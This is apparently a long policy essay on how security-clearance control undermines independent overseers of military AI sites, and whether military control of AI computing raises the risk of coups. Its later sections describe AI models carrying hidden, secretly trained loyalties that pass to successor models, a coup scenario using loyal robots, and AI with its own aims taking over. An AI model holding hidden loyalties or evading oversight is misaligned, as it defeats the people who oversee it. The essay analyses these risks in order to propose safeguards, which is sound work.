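If an overseer needs a security clearance to see the evidence, whoever granted it can stop her from doing her job by withdrawing it, even if no one dismisses her. At a classified American site, the clearance would usually come from the executive branch, and probably from the defence department. Courts rarely examine whether such a decision was justified. Congress could give overseers more protection over their clearances, but they would still rely on the agency's machines, data and specialists, and the agency would still have influence over their careers.

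### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose a civilian inspector at Camp Harrow halts two training runs in the secret hall in one month. A week later the army suspends her clearance, citing her late report of a trip abroad. She keeps her post and her formal power to halt a run, but she can no longer enter the hall or read its logs. The inquiry takes five months. Nobody outside the army can tell whether the late report was the real reason, a pretext or a little of both.

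This inspector depends on the army for access. An overseer can also depend on the agency she oversees in three other ways:

- Career. The agency writes her appraisal, influences her promotion or is where she hopes to work next.
- Information. She sees only the logs, test results and files that the agency gives her, often on its own computers.
- Expertise. She needs the agency's engineers, or its contractor's, to explain what the records mean.

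An inspector whose clearance nobody can revoke may still be reading logs that the unit has edited. An engineer skilled enough to notice the edits may be hoping for a job with the operator, and so have a reason not to report them.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 1988

The leading U.S. case on access to classified information is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base in Washington state that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his past drinking problems and his criminal record, part of which he had left off his application. Because every job at the base was classed as sensitive, the Navy dismissed him without waiting for its appeals board to rule on the clearance.

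Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. The law allowed the Navy to dismiss him only for good cause, and he wanted the Board to decide whether the Navy had been right to deny him clearance. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the Board had no power to decide that. Under the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Board can check whether the agency followed the required steps, whether it actually denied the clearance, and whether it could have moved the employee to a less sensitive post.

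Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, and that an "outside nonexpert body" cannot reasonably review it. An agency counts doubt against the applicant, but the Board would have counted it in Egan's favour by requiring the Navy to prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Blackmun added that the president's control over secrets comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander-in-chief and does not need a grant from Congress.

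The rule covers every civil servant whose post requires a clearance, including an inspector, though Egan himself oversaw nobody and his record gave the Navy an ordinary reason to refuse him. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2013) addresses the government's later argument that the rule also covers "sensitive" posts whose holders see no secrets. A federal appeals court had agreed with the government, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014. An inspector who read only unclassified logs might therefore be no better protected than one who needed a clearance.

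The *Egan* opinion leaves Congress some room to act. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene in military and national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress had not done so for clearances. His argument about expertise would be much weaker if Congress created a review body of security specialists. A president could still use Blackmun's constitutional argument to challenge such a law.

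### The Oppenheimer hearing

Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving the government advice that many officials did not want. He chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the bomb anyway. By late 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant, with a contract due to end on 30 June 1954.

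In December 1953 Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Nichols was a general who had argued for military custody of the bomb in 1948. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The Commission suspended his clearance, chose the three people who heard his case and made the final decision itself. The panel read FBI files that his lawyers never saw. His lead lawyer had no clearance and could not stay in the room for secret evidence. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers and passed on what it heard. The panel voted two to one against him. The Commission then voted four to one against him, the day before his contract ran out.

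Oppenheimer had given the Commission some grounds for concern. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the Commission's majority based its decision on his dishonesty and his friendships rather than his views on the bomb. But the Commission had known about the episode when it confirmed his clearance in 1947, and he had since made powerful enemies, partly through his advice.

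In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision, finding that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. The Commission was a civilian body, so civilian control of clearances does little to protect an overseer who criticises the civilians in charge.

### Senate investigators on a CIA network

Overseers who work on an agency's own computers depend on it for information even if their clearances are secure. From 2009, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated how the CIA had detained and interrogated prisoners after the September 11 attacks. They read the documents at a site the CIA provided, on a CIA network called RDINet. CIA employees reviewed each document before moving it to a shared drive for the Senate staff, according to the CIA inspector general's unclassified summary. Time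 reported that, by agreement, the CIA was not supposed to have access to the computers the Senate staff used.

In January 2014, CIA officials suspected that the committee had obtained an internal review the CIA had not meant to share. Five CIA employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so. After the director, John Brennan, ordered a halt, the CIA's security office began its own inquiry and read Senate staff's emails, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA officers read Senate emails*. The CIA also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, but the inspector general later found that this report was based on inaccurate information.

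Brennan at first publicly denied the allegation. VICE News' *The CIA Just Admitted That It Spied on the US Senate* quotes him as saying "nothing could be further from the truth". He apologised after seeing the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), which investigators finished on 18 July. The Justice Department had told the inspector general ten days earlier that it had no interest in prosecuting anyone.

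Brennan also set up a board to consider discipline. Three of its five members were CIA officers. In the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), the board recommended no discipline. It noted that a message warned users at every log-on that the agency might monitor them. This is a weak defence, because a standard warning does not cancel a specific promise. The board argued more convincingly that the Senate and the CIA had never properly settled the rules for using the network.

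The committee still published a long summary of its findings in December 2014. Its chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, had told the Senate in March that the CIA removed about 920 documents or pages from the network in 2010, after giving her staff access to them. Staff had since printed part of the disputed internal review and locked it in a safe at the Senate, where the CIA could not delete it. Inspectors at a data centre would also need their own copy of the logs, made before the unit could change them.

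### The clearances revoked in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 15 named people, including former president Joe Biden, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest", according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. One was Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the intelligence officer behind the 2019 complaint about Ukraine, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. Whistleblowers in secret work cannot lawfully discuss the classified parts of a case with a lawyer who has no clearance.

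Zaid sued in May. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on 23 December, treated the revocation as unconstitutional punishment for speech. Judge Amir Ali called it "retribution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025), and told the government to restore the clearance from 13 January 2026. The government said it would comply while it appealed. Agencies can still suspend or revoke the clearance through their normal procedures, as Face2Face Africa (2025) notes. Zaid won quickly and clearly by the standards of such cases, but he waited almost ten months for his clearance to be restored.

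President Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had investigated him, sued him or worked for his opponents. Four of the firms won in the district courts. The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals in those cases and in Zaid's on 14 May 2026. One judge asked what would happen if a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. According to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*, the government's lawyer replied that courts could not review even that, and that the only remedies were impeachment, elections and a change in the law. He took the same position on revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026).

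The government relies on the broad language in *Egan* about the president's authority. But the Navy gave Egan its reasons, let him see the evidence and let him reply. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or appeal. Lowell added that agencies normally assess a person first and involve the president only if necessary, but here the president decided first and the agencies carried out his decision. On this view, a court can strike down a punishment for speech without judging whether Zaid is trustworthy.

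Lowell's argument is persuasive for someone in Zaid's position, but it would help the inspector at Camp Harrow much less. The army opened a proper inquiry into her late report and can point to a rule she broke. She would have to prove that the army acted because of the halted runs and not the trip, and the army holds most of the evidence. An agency that follows its procedures could therefore remove a troublesome overseer even if Zaid wins.

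The D.C. Circuit did not appear to have ruled by 19 November 2026. That day, the law firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said he could imagine the government going to the Supreme Court, particularly if the judges disagreed with one another (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

Serving officials have lost clearances too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials at the president's direction. The 37 reportedly included a senior NSA data scientist who specialised in AI.

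Courts have been more willing to make agencies follow their own employment rules, as in the July 2026 ruling on intelligence staff. Law & Crime reported that those rules apply even when the order to dismiss people comes from the highest level. That could slow the removal of an inspector, but a reassignment would not return her to the data hall.

### Changing who decides on access

Governments have tried most of the proposed remedies in other settings, but apparently not yet at a military AI site. The most important is to have a separate body decide overseers' clearances, because an agency that can withdraw their access can get around most of the other protections.

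A separate body that reviews clearance refusals needs the power to make binding decisions. From 1984, Canada had a committee, independent of government departments, that could investigate when a department refused someone a clearance. The committee recommended granting one to Robert Thomson, whom the agriculture department had wanted to hire. The department's top official still refused, and in 1992 Canada's Supreme Court held that the recommendation did not bind him.

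Britain had a better result with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire that searched its equipment for security flaws. Huawei employed the staff, but the British government vetted them, so they didn't depend on the company for their clearance. They still produced findings that hurt Huawei. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the company's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The same solution is harder at Camp Harrow because the army is part of the government that would do the vetting.

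Congress could give decisions about inspectors' clearances to a panel outside the defence department and the intelligence agencies. It might let the army suspend an inspector for ten days if the army sent the panel its evidence, and the panel would then decide. But a panel that knew less than the army might restore a real spy's access. The panel would also need its own investigators, since a defence department agency does most background investigations, and a president might claim the right to overrule it.

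Alternatively, Congress could let a few senior overseers see classified information by virtue of their office, as its own members and federal judges do, so the agency would have no clearance to revoke. But nobody would have vetted these overseers for debts or foreign ties, so this would be reasonable only for people whom the Senate had examined and confirmed.

### Terms, dismissal and appointment

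A fixed term protects an overseer's career only if the government cannot dismiss her before it ends. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. A single long term still removes the need to please whoever decides on reappointment. The drawback at an AI site is that the overseer's knowledge would go out of date, because an inspector in her eighth year might never have worked on models like the ones she was inspecting.

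Allowing removal only for cause would protect her during the term, but Egan had that protection too, and losing his clearance counted as cause. A law for AI inspectors would have to say that losing a clearance is not cause for removal unless the separate panel agrees. Such laws slow the removal of lazy or incompetent inspectors, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* courts are less likely to uphold them for the head of an agency. They may work better for lower-ranking inspectors.

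Under split appointment, no single person chooses the overseers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, has five members who serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, which left it without a quorum. Party balance therefore offers little protection if one person can dismiss the members.

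Congress cannot avoid this problem by choosing the inspectors itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that appointees of congressional leaders may investigate and report but may not enforce the law. Such an appointee could probably read the logs at Camp Harrow but could not order the army to stop a run.

Britain combines all three protections. The investigatory powers commissioner, a senior judge, supervises the intelligence agencies' surveillance. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister, and normally needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament to remove him before his three-year term ends. In 2019 the first commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data unlawfully. His job was secure and he acted independently once he knew of the problem,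 but he had depended on MI5 to tell him. MI5 did so only in early 2019, although a tribunal later found serious failings dating back to 2014.

### Staff and equipment of the overseers' own

A legislature can reduce its dependence on an agency's experts by employing its own. The US Congress did this from 1972 with the Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists studied subjects such as President Reagan's missile defence programme. The Pentagon had to clear the missile defence study before publication, and three chapters were still secret when it came out in 1988. Congress closed the office in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. The Government Accountability Office now has a science and technology team that does some of the same work. Recruiting engineers who understand how frontier AI models are trained would be difficult, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does.

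Senate rules let the intelligence committee determine what clearance its staff must have, in consultation with the director of national intelligence. This gives the staff more protection than an inspector in the executive branch has. But the agencies still decide which documents to hand over, so senators may have to fight for each one.

Monitoring equipment that the operator does not run would make overseers less dependent on the operator for information, and its removal is much easier to notice than a missing line in a log. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts cameras and tamper-evident seals in nuclear plants around the world. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The agency could not prevent this, but it knew at once that it had lost its view of those sites and could tell other governments.

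At a data centre, the equipment could record power use, network traffic or the jobs running on each chip. Power meters are the least intrusive but reveal little. In the earlier example of illegal surveillance at Camp Harrow, the colonel used 500 of the secret hall's 10,000 chips. If those chips had been idle, using them would have raised the share of busy chips by 5 percentage points. If he had taken them from another job, a meter might have shown no change. Recording the jobs would reveal far more, but it would put a copy of very sensitive information in a device that a spy could attack, so the device would need protection as strong as the hall's. Someone would also have to maintain it, and if that person were an army technician, the inspectors would again depend on the army.

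### Evaluators from allied countries

An evaluator from an allied state would get her clearance and salary from her own government, so an American commander could not threaten either. The closest trial of foreign inspection like this is probably a set of exercises that Britain and Norway ran from 2008, in which their teams practised checking the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead without learning its design. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and a measuring device that gave only a yes or no answer. The exercises suggested that foreign inspectors can confirm a few agreed facts without seeing secrets, although neither country had a real weapon to conceal.

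The equivalent at Camp Harrow would be an evaluator who could confirm that a run stayed below an agreed size or that a model had passed a certain test. She would be much less useful for finding abuses that nobody had thought to ask about, because American agencies mark many secrets as closed to all foreigners. The inspector general's report on the CIA's search of Senate files carried that marking. An ally that depends on the United States for its defence may also be reluctant to publish bad news. It would also learn a good deal about American capabilities from her work. If she pressed too hard, the commander would have no power over her clearance, but the US government could withdraw her permission to enter the base.

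## Would military control make a seizure of power harder or easier?

Military control of AI computing would probably make it harder for the head of an AI company to seize power, but easier for a president or a group of officers. The evidence about armies and coups is fairly good, but the arguments about AI are more speculative because they concern systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials.

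### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to defend a state can also overthrow it. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) still calls this problem the central concern of research on civil–military relations, almost thirty years after his first account of it. He now thinks he was right in theory but perhaps not in practice, because American experience since then has shown how much depends on norms. The norm that civilians have a right to be wrong puts a particular strain on officers, who must carry out orders they consider mistaken.

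Scholars call the problem the "guardianship dilemma". *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The traditional view is that a serious foreign threat makes coups more likely because the ruler has to build a stronger army. McMahon and Slantchev tested this reasoning with a mathematical model and found a flaw in it.

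In the model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. If he takes power, he must fight the outside enemy himself, and he gains nothing if the enemy wins. As an invented example, suppose he values supreme power at 1, his present position at 0.5 and defeat at 0. A coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and attempting one lowers his payoff by 0.1.

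If the army has an even chance against the enemy: loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a coup 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.30

If the army has one chance in four: loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and a coup 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.10

The general attempts a coup when facing the weaker enemy but stays loyal when facing the stronger one. If the ruler also knows how serious the threat is, she can always give him an amount of resources that keeps him loyal, though it may be too little to defeat the enemy. Coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than she does, because she may overestimate it and give him enough to make a coup worthwhile. If she underestimates it, her army is loyal but too weak.

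The result fits two studies that McMahon and Slantchev cite, which found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises. But they stress that their own model is not a general model of coups, and it leaves out how plotters organise one.

An army that ran its country's AI data centres would probably know more than ministers about rival countries' progress and about its own models. Ministers might give the army far more computing power than defence required if it told them that a rival was weeks ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted separate analysts to estimate rivals' progress so that an AI project would not rush. Such analysts would also reduce the risk of a coup, by McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning.

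In the model, the army is a single actor that does whatever the general decides. Real plotters have to recruit in secret and win over or block the units outside the plot. Sufficiently capable AI could remove much of that difficulty.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence by doing those people's jobs. The argument concerns systems far more capable than the models of April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

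No army has such a force. But plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because small units have often been enough to seize power when others did not intervene. Davidson and colleagues give the examples of Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers removed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out the coup of 1981.

They identify three risk factors.

| Risk factor | How it might arise | Evidence so far |
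|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | An army trains its robots to obey both the law and the president, but never settles which comes first | Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping to the law; robots without operators are a forecast |
| AI secretly loyal to one person | The head of an AI project has his models build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which pass it on until it reaches the army | Researchers have trained models to hide their aims; a loyalty that spreads through several generations is conjecture |
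| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few executives or officials keep the strongest models for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves | Developers already use models for months before releasing them; a lead large enough to defeat a state is conjecture |

In an experiment on secret loyalty, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to Davidson and colleagues, teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. This suggests that an inspector at Camp Harrow would need the right to examine the training data as well as the finished model, but the army might classify that data.

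The case for the third risk factor relies on forecasts of how fast AI would improve once it could do all the research on its own successors. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months as three years at recent rates. This is one researcher's estimate of something that has never happened, but if it did, a project with a four-month lead could be years ahead of anyone trying to inspect it.

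The risk factors can also reinforce one another. In one hypothetical scenario, the US government puts all frontier AI development into a single "Project Prometheus" in 2030. Its director gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and uses it to make every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy drones and robots built with those systems. When the president tries to escalate a war, robots loyal to the director surround the White House. The director is a government appointee, not a general or the head of a company, so taking AI away from private owners would not have prevented this coup.

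A plotter who uses AI to seize power might not keep that power for long. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI with hidden aims of its own might help with a coup and then take over. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that such a plotter cannot easily use people to keep the AI under control.

### How refusals add up

Suppose a general orders the staff at Camp Harrow to retrain a military model so that it obeys him even when he breaks the law. He needs five people: one to prepare the training data, one to review the code, one to start the run, one to release the weights and one to approve the model for use. Each refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If he needs k people, then

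chance that all of them comply = 0.8 × 0.8 × … (k times) = 0.8^k

The second column of the table gives the results. The other two columns change the assumptions.

| People needed | Chance that all comply if each refuses independently with probability 0.2 | Chance if the general has picked people who refuse with probability 0.02 | Chance if copies of one AI model, which all decide alike, do the jobs |
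|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

If a general needs five people to seize power, and each would independently obey four times out of five, the chance that all five obey is 0.33. The group is therefore a fairly strong barrier, even though each person is a weak one. Automation weakens that barrier quickly. If AI that never refuses takes over four of the five jobs, the general's chance of success rises to 0.80.

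The protection also disappears if one person appoints everyone, because that person can choose people unlikely to refuse. Ten people picked this way give slightly less protection than one ordinary employee. Rulers do appoint for loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev note, for example, that Saddam Hussein drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority for Iraq's security services. Even a leader who did not screen for obedience might choose people with similar backgrounds and views, who would tend to comply or refuse together.

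Independent appointments can restore some of the protection. If a legislature or a court chose two of the ten, and each of those two refused with probability 0.2, the chance that all ten complied would fall from 0.82 to 0.54. This works only if the general cannot proceed without them.

For refusals to stop a leader, he must also be unable to replace the people who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. If three people each have an independent 0.2 probability of refusing, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99 per cent. The two refusals in 1973 still caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months. At a classified data centre, the public might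 never learn that anyone had refused.

AI models make the assumption of independence even less realistic, because copies of one model will probably respond similarly to the same order. If a model reliably refused unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them, which could make it a better safeguard than a human workforce. That safeguard would depend on who trained the model and who could retrain it.

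Nobody has measured how often people refuse orders of this kind, so the figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. The historical record does show that some people refuse and that leaders try to appoint people who will obey.

### What military command would add and remove

One argument for military command is that officers have duties that company employees do not. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, not to serve a particular person. Military law requires them to obey lawful orders, and a court martial can punish them for carrying out orders that are plainly criminal. Mature democracies seldom have military coups, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too.

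Military command would also take power away from company heads. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects the most likely people to build secret loyalties into AI models, because they control the training and may have replaced the employees who would notice. Aschenbrenner preferred a government project partly because he trusted the state's checks more than he trusted a chief executive. If the army only guarded the data centres, chief executives would keep their power. Officers or civilian inspectors would have to examine how the company trained its models to reduce that power.

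The duty to refuse is clearest when an order is obviously criminal. American military law generally presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys takes a personal risk. An instruction to change a model's training data would probably look routine to the person receiving it. A court martial is also a weak deterrent against helping a president seize power, because the president can pardon anyone convicted.

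Officers have a harder choice when an elected leader abuses power without giving them an openly criminal order. According to War on the Rocks, obeying makes them complicit in weakening democracy, while disobeying may split the armed forces. The Indian army faced this choice in the 1970s, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. She called an election in 1977, and voters removed her. The army's tradition of obedience ruled out a coup against her, but it could not have guaranteed that election.

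The main argument against military command is that it would put AI computing and weapons under one hierarchy. A company head who wanted to seize power would first have to gain control of weapons, by secretly building loyalty to themselves into AI systems that the army buys, breaking into the army's networks or raising a force in secret. A commander who already controlled both AI training and drones could skip that step, as could a president whom both the trainers and the drone units had to obey.

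Secrecy would increase the risk of a seizure of power. At a commercial site, employees, customers and outside testers may notice something wrong. If the army classified the whole site, fewer people could see the work, and the army would influence which of them kept their clearances. In the refusal example, the general would need fewer people and would have more say in choosing them.

Research on coups offers some support for keeping AI data centres out of military control. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* summarises work by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command. A civilian agency that controlled the computing might similarly obstruct officers who planned a coup, though the analogy is loose because a data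 centre cannot fight soldiers. Rival forces also protect whoever is in office, so they would do little to stop a president who wants to stay there illegally.

### One project or several

Military control and centralisation are different things, since an army could command several competing AI projects and a civilian agency could run the only one. But a government that wanted full command would find a single project easier to control. Most published arguments about seizures of power compare one project with several.

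Davidson and colleagues give three reasons why a single project would make a coup more likely.

- Outsiders would know too little about its methods to audit it. Its own AI might have to do the checking, and that AI could share the hidden loyalty it was supposed to find.
- Without competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models with anyone else.
- The government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their systems.

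Several projects of similar ability could test one another's models, and an army could use one company's AI to monitor another's.

A single project also has advantages. It would not need to race domestic rivals, could spend more on safety and might protect its weights better. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, accepts that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

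Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it "very unclear" whether centralisation would be better, but tentatively concludes that it would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. Two of the three people who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* also wrote this paper, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support.

Barnett and Scher worry most about people losing control of AI, but they also rate lasting authoritarian rule as more likely under a national project than under lightly regulated companies. None of the four futures they compare gets a low rating for that risk, not even the worldwide halt they favour.

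These arguments are all judgements, since no country has tried either arrangement with AI as powerful as the kind discussed here. The argument about dependence on a single supplier is the best supported, because it already applies to ordinary software. The argument about audits is weaker, because it assumes that one project would be far ahead of everyone else.

Having several projects also means having more leaders who might try to seize power. The projects may also be less independent than they look. Davidson and colleagues warn that separate arms makers could share a hidden flaw if they all used AI from the same developer. Similarly, three companies would offer less protection if one army owned their land, gave their staff security clearance and could order all of them to stop work or hide it.

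### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues propose three groups of safeguards. The first is rules that developers would train into their models and write into government contracts. AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders should pass through several officials or need several senior approvals, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Armies should also use AI from more than one independent developer.

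The second group would make those rules hard to evade. Independent auditors would examine each model, its training data and the code that produced it. Different teams would control different stages of training. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so that later checks could reveal tampering. Security would have to guard against a company's own executives as well as thieves and, at a military site, against the commander too.

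The third group would spread knowledge and power among more people. Developers would tell auditors, some of their own employees and legislators from all major parties what their models could do and who was using the computing. They would share strategic planning abilities widely but restrict military abilities, which several public bodies would supervise.

For a centralised project, Davidson and colleagues recommend a partnership with companies instead of nationalisation, and oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allies. They also suggest that the legislature approve appointments to and removals from the top posts. This would help with both problems in the refusal example, because the leader could not fill those posts alone or quickly replace officials who refused. Congress would need to extend the approval requirement to the people who approve training runs and release weights, since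 a director loyal to the leader could otherwise appoint them all.

They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argue that some would be hard to remove alone. One of their examples is a contract, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can exclude a supplier that insists on those terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Excluding such suppliers leaves the government with more compliant ones, much as the general at Camp Harrow ended up with more compliant staff.
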